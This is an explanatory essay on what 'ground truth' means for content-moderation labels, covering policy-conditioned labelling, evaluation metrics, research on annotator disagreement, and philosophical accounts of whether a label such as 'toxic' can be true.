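# Ground truth in content moderation: observable fact or defensible policy judgement

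## What does ground truth mean in content moderation?

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform allows and acting on the ones it does not. Large platforms carry far more posts than people could read, so they use classifiers, programs that predict whether a post breaks a rule. To train a classifier or test how well it works, developers need posts that are already labelled. The ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct. When a company describes a classifier as 95% accurate, it means that the classifier's output matched the label on 95 out of every 100 posts.

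The percentage is only as good as the labels, and in moderation it is not obvious what makes a label right. Few people would dispute the label "cat" on a photograph of a cat, but readers do dispute the label "toxic" on a comment. Platforms also sometimes rewrite their rules for removing comments.

### One post and two policies

Suppose someone writes on a social network, "Ruritanians are lazy and dishonest, every last one of them." Ruritania is an imaginary country. The post insults a whole nationality but doesn't threaten anyone.

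Suppose also that two platforms have different policies, a policy being the written rules on which content is allowed, including the detailed internal guidance that reviewers apply. The first platform's policy reads: "Do not post demeaning generalisations about people because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion." The second platform's reads: "Do not post threats of violence. Everything else is allowed." The same Ruritanian post violates the first policy but not the second. A label that records whether a post violates a policy is therefore policy-conditioned: it is correct or incorrect only relative to a named policy version, meaning the text of a policy as it stood at a given time. Whether the post is toxic in some sense independent of either policy is a separate question.

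Developers now build such pairs on purpose. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model that reads a policy and a text and outputs whether the text complies. Their training data paired the same texts with contradictory policies, from a hate-speech policy broad enough to cover microaggressions to one that prohibits only violent threats against a few groups. A model that had learned only what hateful language usually sounds like would fail on this data, because the right answer changes with the policy. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on another moderation model, uses a similar training method that pairs one text with two neighbouring category definitions, so that the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

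### From publication to label

On a large platform, software would probably assess the Ruritanian post first. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, a post sent to a person joins a reviewer's queue, sometimes with added context, such as a note that some people use a particular slur about themselves. A reviewer who needs help can escalate the post to subject experts. The reviewer's decision determines what happens to the post, and Meta uses every such decision to train its technology.

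Labels for testing a classifier usually get more care than this. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the system enforce rules. For such tests, companies may keep a golden set, which is a small collection of items that the most trusted experts have labelled.

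Companies rarely publish the details of how they get from post to score, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole process for a benchmark of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The team started from Bluesky's policy, which they count at about 3,000 words, compared with about 26,000 for Meta's. For annotation (assigning labels to content for training or evaluation), they relied on Bluesky's short label definitions. The one for intolerance reads "Contains discrimination against protected groups." Another covers rude or disrespectful comments that serve no constructive purpose. The five-word definition of intolerance doesn't tell an annotator whether calling a nationality lazy, as the Ruritanian post does, counts as discrimination or is merely disrespectful.

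Two of the researchers labelled 100 trial posts separately, reviewed their disagreements, and wrote a codebook of additional rules for hard cases such as artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism. They then labelled the full set independently, judging each post without the surrounding conversation. They disagreed about 31 of 1,000 posts drawn at random from the network. They resolved 21 of these through discussion, which led to further changes in the guidelines, and a third researcher decided the remaining 10.

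The team labelled 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, a prevalence (the share of content that violates the policy) of 2.7%. The annotators had disagreed about more posts than they finally counted as violations. The team lists as a limitation that the three annotators were not professional moderators, and Bluesky does not publish the rules its own human moderators follow. Still, these labels are the benchmark's ground truth, and it scores every classifier against them.

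### How the scores work

Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. A program that flagged nothing would correctly classify 97.3% of the random Bluesky posts. Developers therefore prefer measures calculated only from flagged or violating posts.

Suppose 10 of the 100 posts in a test set violate the generalisations policy, according to the ground truth. A classifier flags 8 posts, including 6 of those 10.

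- Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy: 6 out of 8, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags: 6 out of 10, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that correctly flagged only one post would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.18.

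The same classifier, with the same 8 flags, scores worse against labels made under the threats-only policy. If 4 of the 100 posts contain a threat and the classifier flagged 2 of them, precision drops to 0.25, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.33. The classifier looks half as good only because the labels have changed.

On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's own moderation system a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation by their labels, but it caught only about one violation in eight. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy in its instructions, reached an F1 of 0.60. The team also took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, and judged only 83.7% of them unsafe. Bluesky may have been too strict with the other 160 or so, or the three researchers, working without the moderators'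 internal guidance, may have misread Bluesky's rules. The scores count all of these posts against Bluesky because the researchers' labels serve as the ground truth.

A different measure describes the annotators themselves. Kappa is the agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say that two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts, and that 5 of the flagged posts are the same. Both flag 5 posts, each flags 5 that the other does not, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90 posts out of 100, which sounds high. But two people who each flagged 10 posts blindly would both flag a given post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and so would agree on 82% of posts without reading any. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a fraction of the most there could be above chance:

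(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The Bluesky annotators had a kappa of 0.813, which researchers conventionally call substantial or better. That figure covers all 4,000 posts, many of which the team picked because they were likely to be harmful, and about 30% of the whole set is unsafe. On the random posts, the two annotators agreed 96.9% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.41 if each of them flagged about 27 posts. Even a high kappa would show only that the annotators agree, which they could also do if they misread the policy in the same way.

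### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the technical sense of "ground truth" to military reconnaissance. The earliest uses he found are in documents from early 1964 in the CIA's archives, and the first civilian use in print dates from 1965. An aircraft carried a sensor over a site, and people on the ground recorded what was there so that analysts could check the sensor's readings against the record. One of the 1964 documents asked for the previous day's weather hour by hour, photographs of the target and an analysis of every exposed material.

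Some specialists disliked the phrase "ground truth" from early on. Williams (1972), of the US Geological Survey, called it "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" in *Thermography*, because it suggested that one need only look at a thing on the ground to learn the truth about it. He preferred "field observations". Woodhouse adds that every measurement is approximate, including those that people make on the spot, so scientists really have an "accepted reference value" from a method they trust more. Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* used simulations to show that errors in the ground data can make a classification's measured accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

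All of this criticism assumes that reports about the site can be right or wrong. If two field teams report different soil temperatures, a third can go back with a better thermometer and check.

*Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) describes how the meaning of ground truth loosened when machine learning adopted the term. In geography, it meant direct observation on location, which people used to check more distant data. In machine learning, it means the expected outputs that a model's outputs are compared with, and these may be "obtained by any means". *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) defines it more bluntly as whatever the system assumes to be true.

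Nobody can check a label for the Ruritanian post by visiting a site. The soldier on the ground could see things that were not visible from the aircraft, but the annotators of the Bluesky benchmark had the same text and pictures as the classifiers. If their labels deserve more trust, it is because the annotators read better, know the policy better, or have the authority to decide. The post may still contain something to detect, since a skilled reader may well notice what a program misses. But the name "ground truth" no longer guarantees that the reference comes from a closer look at the thing itself, which was the old reason for trusting it.

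### How researchers build the answers they test against

The fullest account of people making a ground truth comes from outside moderation. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, reports on two years he spent in a European image-processing laboratory. He followed three computer scientists working on saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of a picture that draw the eye. What draws the eye varies from person to person, as does what counts as toxic. For years the field had no agreed reference data for ordinary photographs.

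An earlier team had avoided the difficulty in 2007 by asking only for the single most salient object in a picture. It threw out pictures with several candidates, had three people draw a box around the object in each of the rest, and kept a picture only if the boxes largely overlapped. Agreement in the resulting data was strong, in part because the team had removed the pictures on which people might have disagreed.

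The three scientists wanted an algorithm that could handle messier pictures, with several objects and with faces, and rank what mattered in them. No existing ground truth covered this, so they made one. They collected 800 photographs, 632 of them with people's faces, and avoided celebrities because viewers look at familiar faces for reasons the algorithm was not meant to model. Thirty paid online workers drew boxes around whatever caught their attention. The scientists overlaid the boxes, kept the areas that enough workers had marked, and then spent a week tracing outlines by hand. They used 250 of the pictures to design their algorithm and the rest to test it against published rivals, all of which it outperformed.

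A leading conference turned the paper down in June 2014. The reviewers mainly complained that the team had tested the algorithm only on its own ground truth. The scientists thought this missed the point, because the older collections contained hardly any faces and the older algorithms would have won on them. A year later they submitted the same algorithm and data to a smaller conference, this time presenting the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize. Jaton concludes that scores can rank two algorithms only if both aim at the same, or nearly the same, targets.

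Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, later sorted the choices behind any ground truth into three kinds: how to define the problem, which data to collect, and how to label them. The Bluesky benchmark involved all three. Its makers used Bluesky's categories except spam, decided how to sample the posts, and labelled them themselves. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument to every ground truth, even those based on instruments. One of their examples is a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy when the reference data had 14 terrain types. Its developers merged these into 5, trained a new classifier, and got 92%. They argue that the right set of labels depends on what the people planning a landing need to know.

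It is less clear how much follows from this for moderation. The labels in a reference set are not arbitrary just because people made it, and they can be wrong in the way a map can put a river in the wrong place. The workers in Jaton's study also had no rulebook. The scientists asked them what caught their eye, and an honest answer to that can hardly be mistaken. A moderator judging the Ruritanian post has to apply the generalisations policy, and can apply it incorrectly.

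### Three answers

There are three main accounts of what makes a moderation label correct.

On the first view, a correct label records a property of the text. The Ruritanian post is toxic, or toxic to some degree, in roughly the way a soil sample is acidic. Annotators measure that property, and when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The two platforms differ only in what they do about the post.

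On the second view, a correct label summarises opinion. If 70 of 100 readers find the post toxic, that count is the fact, and a single "yes" is shorthand for it. Google's Perspective API, a comment-scoring service due to close at the end of December 2026, takes a similar approach. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly by its effect on readers, as one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to a passage from the service's website, reproduced by the forum software maker Discourse, the developers trained the model on people's ratings of comments, on a scale from very toxic to very healthy.

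The third account treats a label as a judgement under a policy, which is correct if it is defensible, meaning that a reasonable reading of the applicable policy supports it and others can check the reasons for it. The Bluesky team worked this way, and so did Chakrabarti and colleagues, who write that a model like theirs has to be scored against "policy-conditioned ground truth".

The three views lead to different conclusions in simple cases. Suppose an annotator marks the Ruritanian post "acceptable". If toxicity is a property of the text and the post has it, the annotator has misread the post. If the truth is the spread of opinion, the annotator is one of the 30 readers in 100 who did not find it toxic, and the answer belongs in the data. If a label is a judgement under a policy, nobody can assess the annotator's answer without knowing which policy the annotator was applying.

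## How much do people disagree about toxicity, and what does that show?

When thousands of annotators disagree over thousands of comments, misclicks are a less convincing explanation than they are for one annotator who marks the Ruritanian post "acceptable". *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) suggests that there may be no correct label for whether a comment is toxic. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how often people disagree, about which comments, and why.

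### What ordinary readers think

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and five people rated each one. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

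That figure overstates how divided people are about ordinary posts, because the team chose many comments that people were likely to disagree about. In a pilot study, agreement was 90% for comments with Perspective API scores below 0.1, about 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% for those above 0.9. The team then took half of its comments from the disputed range between 0.5 and 0.8.

The five-point scale also inflates the disagreement, since "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" count as different answers. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reused the data but counted "moderately toxic" and above as toxic and everything else as not toxic. At least four of the five annotators then agreed on about 70% of the comments in a test sample. The annotators split three to two on the rest.

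People disagree much less about posts drawn at random, because most posts on a social network are obviously harmless. The Bluesky annotators rarely differed on such posts, though their shared codebook may also have helped. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless we know how the researchers chose the posts. Published kappas for hate speech range from 0.19 to 0.98, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), and they tend to be lower when annotators have more categories.

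Some of the variation depends on who the annotators are. Holding other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others. That increase would take someone who flags 30% of comments to about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for those who called it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. People who had seen others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they were used to worse. The team found no significant difference between men and women, or between liberals and conservatives.

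Kumar's participants also said whether each comment should be allowed online at all. Chen and Lee (2026) analysed those answers in *Whose Judgments Count?*, so their study isn't independent evidence. Women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian participants had the highest rate of any racial group, at 39%. Neither women nor Asian participants rated the comments as more toxic than others did, so they must have differed in what they thought should happen to a toxic comment. About 30% of all participants would never remove anything, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

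These gaps between groups are small compared with the overall disagreement. A three-point difference between men and women cannot explain why five annotators split three to two on 30% of comments, so most of the disagreement must be between people in the same groups.

Small gaps may still matter once a developer turns opinions into decisions. Chen and Lee simulated moderation teams of 20 people drawn from the survey. For each comment, one team member's answer decided whether it stayed up. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the share of toxicity removed, measured by women's ratings, fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even when the team matched the US population, Black and LGB users got the least protection. The simulated moderators had no rules to follow except their own opinions, so the results don't describe any real platform, but they show a risk for developers who collect opinions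 from whoever is available and call the result ground truth.

### Experts and moderators

Experts and crowd annotators also disagree with each other. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research paper, compared 104 US crowd annotators with trust-and-safety experts, who typically write the guidelines for such work. Both groups judged a chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A kappa-like measure of agreement between the two groups was 0.20.

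In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user had raised the question. Of the 104 annotators, 70 considered this safe, but the experts marked it unsafe because of bias. The experts also marked a cheerful chat about the Fourth of July as unsafe because it dealt with fireworks, which are regulated goods. An annotator who didn't know that a policy covers regulated goods would probably not think of that. When Wang and colleagues compared the reasons each group gave, agreement was highest on political content, at 0.40, and lowest on breaches of "policy-specific guidelines", at 0.13. They interpret the gap as a difference between the experts' knowledge of company policy and the crowd's knowledge, from experience, of what hurts people.

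The experts' labels are also open to question. In *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), one expert chose each label and five others verified it. A verifier may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so nobody knows how often the six would have disagreed if they had worked separately. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that expert annotators working separately disagree more over hateful posts than over harmless ones.

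Volunteer moderators on Reddit are a better test of what happens when people apply rules, because they enforce the written rules of their own communities. Koshy and colleagues found only two earlier studies that directly measured how often such moderators disagree. When two moderators reviewed the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other. The samples were small, at 222 and 134 comments. In 26% to 28% of cases, moderators' answers also differed from what had happened to the comment. Yet five of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were rare. One of them admitted that moderators seldom even know about each other's decisions.

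Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, looked for disputes in 4.3 million moderation decisions logged over five years in 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, two or more moderators, which could be people or bots, had taken opposite actions. For instance, a racism filter removed a comment in which a user joked about being a "fellow europoor", and a person later restored it. Bots were involved in 46% of disputes by one of the paper's counts and 87% by another, so the one-in-seven figure is a poor guide to how often two people disagree. The logs also don't capture cases where a second moderator would have decided differently but never saw the decision.

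They are more useful for comparing rules. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones, while formatting rules accounted for about 11% of the undisputed cases. Anyone can check whether a comment is too short, but whether it is trolling depends on its author's intent. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experts correct novices, but the difference could also arise because senior moderators get the last word.

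### Where people agree

In the Google study, the crowd's answers matched the experts' most closely on conversations that were either clearly benign or extreme. By topic, the correlation between the two groups was about 0.96 for violence and gore and 0.25 for personal insults, though some topics had only a handful of conversations. One "extreme" conversation, in which the user mocked immigrants and the chatbot replied blandly, still divided the crowd, with 43% calling it safe and 49% unsafe. The severity rating covered the whole conversation, but the annotators were judging only the last reply, so some of them may have been answering a different question from others.

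Democrats and Republicans agree more than one might expect about which hateful posts to remove. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked whether they would remove them. The descriptions randomly varied the group attacked, the writer, and the severity, which ranged from criticism to incitement. Members of both parties were more likely to remove severe posts and posts that attacked Black people or Jews rather than White people. Neither party treated posts from the other more harshly. The main exception to this agreement was posts against Palestinians, which only Democrats chose to remove more often than posts against White people. Democrats also underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people.

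For most kinds of post, Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act. The largest gap, for removing posts with dehumanising language, was 24.9 points. So two people who rank ten posts in the same order can still disagree about three of the labels, if one would remove the worst three posts and the other the worst six. The study probably makes agreement look easier than it is, because participants read a summary of how severe the posts were, while a moderator has to work that out from the post.

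Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested whether people who agreed on the facts would also agree on removal. They showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two false headlines each and told them that fact-checkers had established the headlines were false. Democrats wanted a headline removed 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Some participants still believed the headlines, but even among those who accepted that a headline was false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023) also found that partisan differences remained among people whose factual beliefs were accurate. Both studies concern misinformation, where the factual question is at least clear. With insults, people may disagree both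 about what a comment means and about what to do with it.

### Why annotators disagree

Five annotators could pass the Ruritanian post for five different reasons:

| Cause | Why the annotator passes the post | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Clicked without reading it | A second look |
| Missing context | Assumes that the author is a Ruritanian teasing friends | The author's profile or the rest of the thread |
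| Unclear instructions | Thinks that "toxic" covers only threats and slurs | A definition |
| Ambiguous text | Reads it as a parody of prejudice | Possibly nothing, if the wording fits both readings |
| Different values | Understands the insult but thinks that people should put up with it | Possibly nothing |

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues used a similar list of causes in *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), but left out unclear instructions. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that they found subjectivity to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. In practice the causes are hard to separate, because all five annotators give the same answer.

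One way to detect carelessness is to show annotators the same post again a week later. Someone with a settled view should repeat their first answer, while someone who clicked at random may well give a different one. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends such checks, but could cite no earlier hate-speech study that had used them. Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators' beliefs can also change, so a different answer is not always a mistake.

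Asking more people also helps, because random slips leave a recognisable pattern. If every comment had an obvious label and each annotator got it wrong by accident with probability *p*, five annotators would split three to two with probability 10 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)². With a slip rate of 10%, that would happen on about 8% of comments. In Koshy's sample of the survey data, it happened on 30%, which would require a slip rate of about 22%. Slips would also be equally common at every Perspective score, but the pilot study found that disagreement was concentrated in the middle. Some annotators may have wavered between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic, but carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a similar result from research on whether one sentence implies another, where disagreement persisted as researchers collected more answers.

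Annotators may disagree about a text because they have too little information about its context. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets under different assumptions about context. They asked, for example, whether an offensive text would become acceptable if its author belonged to the group it mentioned. The majority label for a text could change with the assumption. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which an annotator cannot judge without knowing who wrote it.

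Annotators' reasons for their labels can help rule out misreading as a cause of disagreement. In the HateXplain dataset, annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts where annotators disagreed over whether the label should be "hate speech" or "offensive". It measured the overlap between each pair of annotators as the number of words both had highlighted divided by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. If misreading were the cause, we would expect them to have highlighted different words. More likely, they saw the same insult and disagreed about whether it was bad enough to count as hate speech. The test cannot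 rule out ambiguity, however, because one annotator may take the highlighted words as sarcasm and another may take them literally.

For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in conversations, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. The categories included errors, differences of perspective, and disagreements that follow from an earlier one. For instance, if two people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, they will also disagree about what makes it toxic. Counting these disagreements separately makes people look more divided than they are. The team often found it hard to assign a single cause to a disagreement.

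Discussion can reveal how much disagreement is avoidable. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators who knew Myanmar's politics labelled the same posts and talked over their differences. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. Much of the original disagreement must have come from problems that discussion could fix, such as unclear instructions, which detailed written guidelines are also meant to fix. But some annotators may just have given way to their partners.

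### Does disagreement mean that there is no fact?

Disagreement about whether comments are toxic does not show that there is no fact about whether they are, because people also disagree about plain facts. The participants in Appel's study rated 20% of the headlines as accurate right after reading that fact-checkers had established that they were false. Arhin and colleagues mention a well-known image dataset that mislabels a kayak as a dolphin.

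So the argument needs another premise, roughly that if a question has a correct answer, people who understand the question, know the relevant facts and think carefully will come to agree on it. The kayak is then no longer a counterexample, because whoever mislabelled it would presumably concede the mistake on a second look. But the premise is too strong. The question of who committed a burglary has a correct answer, yet two careful detectives with the same file may never agree on it.

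A defender of the argument could reply that the detectives lack evidence, whereas every word of the Ruritanian post is on the screen. If well-informed people still disagree when nothing is missing, perhaps there is nothing left to discover. This is a better argument, but it needs disagreement among well-informed people who are answering the same question, and most of the surveys don't show that. Kumar's participants saw comments without the surrounding conversation, and took a median of 13 minutes for the whole survey. They also didn't all mean the same thing by "toxic". When the team asked people in a pilot study what they looked for, about 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on identity, 19% profanity and 16% threats. About a tenth mentioned comments that were off-topic or unconstructive. If one annotator counts swearing and another doesn't, both may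 be right about the question they had in mind.

Experience can make people better readers, so differences between groups don't prove that annotators are only expressing their values. In one of the Google conversations, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied with enthusiasm. Among Black annotators, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 44% of White annotators, some of whom may not have recognised the reference to racist murders. Wang and colleagues also mention a study in which community members spotted gang-related items that specially trained social-work graduates had missed. If some people notice things that others miss, part of the disagreement is about facts, and a majority vote could overrule the people who got them right.

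Some HateXplain annotators highlighted the same words but chose different labels, and some partisans accepted that a headline was false but disagreed about removing it. These disagreements are the most persuasive evidence for the argument because other causes are less plausible. They are still compatible with toxicity being a real property that comes in degrees, since people might perceive the same degree but disagree about how much is too much. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that the text alone determines a correct yes-or-no label, because someone has to choose the cut-off, and careful people choose different ones. Agreement would not prove that a correct label exists, since people who share the same values will agree whether or not there is one.

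The studies show that a majority label for an undefined word like "toxic" depends on whom the developers asked and what those people took the word to mean. They also show that outsiders can't reliably reproduce experts' policy labels from common sense. Reddit moderators disagreed on 13% to 23% of the comments even though they had written rules, which is the most relevant result for the view that a label is a judgement under a policy. Written rules don't guarantee agreement, but they let moderators ask which decision the rule supports. Sometimes one moderator will have misapplied the rule, but in other cases a reasonable reading may support both decisions.

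## In what sense can a label such as "toxic" be true?

Someone who labels the Ruritanian post "toxic" is stating that the post is toxic, and the label is true if that statement is true. It is harder to say what would make the statement true. The labeller might be describing something that a careful observer can find in the post, or how certain readers would react to it. They might also be taking a side in a permanent argument about the word, or describing the post's standing under a set of rules. Philosophers have worked out each of these ideas for other cases, including colours, works of art and banknotes.

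### An observable property

Some facts about the post are observable. It has ten words, names a nationality, accuses its members of two faults and allows no exceptions. Two people who disagreed about any of this could settle it by rereading the post.

On the simplest account, toxicity is one more fact of this kind. That would explain why some posts seem toxic to almost everyone who reads them. A defender of this account can say that toxicity belongs to the act of posting certain words in a certain setting, rather than to the words alone. The ten words are an insult when a stranger posts them, but a Ruritanian charity might quote them to show what Ruritanians put up with.

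The account is harder to defend when two people agree on all the observable facts and still disagree about the label, as some of the HateXplain annotators seem to have done. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) observed that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera agree on what would make either of them right, while people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not. Two annotators who both see that the post insults a nationality, but disagree about whether it is toxic or merely rude, are like the people arguing about whether the picture is art. A researcher can make toxicity a measured construct by defining "toxic" so tightly that observation settles the question, but the researcher then has to choose the definition.

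### What suitable readers would find offensive

On one common view, a ripe tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Philosophers call such a property response-dependent, because whether a thing has it depends on how certain observers would respond in certain conditions. Redness is still a property of the tomato, and someone looking at the tomato under a green lamp can be wrong about whether it is red.

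On the response-dependent account, a post is toxic if and only if suitable readers, in suitable conditions, would find it offensive. If 70 of 100 readers find a post toxic, their replies are only evidence of how suitable readers would respond, whereas someone who takes the spread of opinion as the truth would treat that result as the whole answer. The replies may be poor evidence if the readers were in a hurry or missed a reference. People who didn't recognise the phrase "the lynching tree", for example, were not suitable judges of that conversation, however many of them there were.

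The definition is incomplete. The suitable readers could be Ruritanians, all users of the network, or people with no stake in the matter. They could see the post alone or in its thread. The response could be feeling hurt, expecting others to feel hurt, or wanting to leave the discussion. Someone must also decide how many of the readers have to respond that way. People settle the equivalent questions about colour without much argument, because most eyes work alike. Kumar's survey suggests that readers of comments are less alike, so the choice of readers can change whether a post counts as toxic.

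A label such as "toxic" becomes an ordinary factual claim once someone specifies which readers count, how much context they see, what reaction matters and how many of them must have it. For example, "at least half of adult Ruritanians who read this post in its thread would find it offensive" is true or false, and a good survey could test it. But the post doesn't determine these choices, and it would be circular to define suitable readers as those who judge toxicity correctly.

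The account also doesn't cover many of the labels that platforms need. The experts in the Google study marked the Fourth of July chat as unsafe under a rule about regulated goods, which applies whether or not any reader would take offence.

### An essentially contested concept

Gallie wanted to explain why some arguments never end even though people on every side have good reasons. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He began with an imaginary sport, like skittles, in which one team bowls for speed, another for direction and others for height, swerve or spin. The sport has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Every team's supporters think that theirs does, and they disagree about the standard as well as the result. A fine performance by the fast bowlers may win over a wavering supporter of another team, but no general principle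 puts speed above direction.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
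6. All sides accept the authority of an original example, such as a tradition, from which their uses derive.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides helps to keep up or develop what was good in that example.

"Toxic" fits some of these conditions well. Kumar's participants looked for different things in a toxic comment. Someone who ranks attacks on identity first will judge the Ruritanian post more harshly than someone who mainly objects to swearing, because the post contains no swearing. People also keep inventing new ways to insult each other. The fifth condition fits researchers and campaigners who argue over the word, but an annotator working alone may not know that others use it differently.

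The first condition is a problem because toxicity is a failing, not an achievement. One could argue that the real dispute is over a valued opposite of toxicity, such as healthy discussion. But the requirement of a shared example would remain. Gallie noted that many different political movements claim to draw on the French Revolution, but people who argue about toxicity have no comparable model they all accept.

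This gap matters because Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. With a confused concept, people use one word for two things, and they would stop arguing if they used two words. "Toxic" seems to be partly confused and partly contested. Some disagreement about toxicity looks like confusion, and separate labels for swearing and for contempt towards a group would end it. Other disputes would continue, because two people can agree that a post shows contempt for a nationality and still disagree about how much of that contempt to allow in an open discussion.

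To the extent that "toxic" is contested, there is no single standard for whether the label is true. Gallie still thought that an argument could have "a definite logical force" even for people it fails to convert, so an annotator can have better or worse reasons for a label. He also mentioned an old way of dealing with a disputed word, in which someone proposes a meaning and the disputants agree to follow it. A platform does roughly this when it writes a policy, though it usually imposes the meaning instead of seeking agreement. The policy can settle what counts as a violation on that platform without settling what "toxic" really means.

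### An institutional fact

The phrase "counts as" is central to the American philosopher John Searle's account of money, governments and games. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) writes that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill because people collectively accept it as one, and that its physics and chemistry would not be enough to make it one. He calls this an institutional fact, and gives such facts the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In American football, for example, carrying the ball across a line counts as a touchdown. Searle's dog can watch a man carry the ball across the line but cannot see a touchdown, because it does not understand the rules that make the event a touchdown.

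In the Ruritanian example, X is the post, Y is a violation, and C is the first platform while its generalisations policy is in force. On the second platform, the same post does not count as a violation. The formula can also apply to its own results, so a violation may count as a strike against the author's account, and three strikes may count as grounds for suspending it. Searle points out that such statuses carry rights and duties. A post's status as a violation, for example, may give a moderator a duty to remove it and its author a right to appeal.

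"This post violated the platform's policy on 1 March" can be objectively true, even though it states a fact that exists only because people accept certain rules. Searle separates two senses of "objective". Things are objective in the first sense if they exist whatever anyone thinks of them, which is true of mountains but not of money. Statements are objective in the second sense if they are true or false regardless of the speaker's attitudes, which is true of "Rembrandt was born in 1606" but not of "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens". The statement that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill can be objective in the second sense although money is not objective in the first, so anyone who denies it is mistaken. The statement about the post can be objective in the same way.

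Searle's account applies to "violation" more easily than to "toxic". Being toxic is a status on a platform that defines a category called "toxic" and attaches consequences to it, but there is no such status where nobody has decided what counts as toxic. The account also depends on collective acceptance. Many users dislike the rules they post under, but they may still accept that the platform makes the rules, much as football supporters who hate the offside rule accept that an offside goal doesn't stand.

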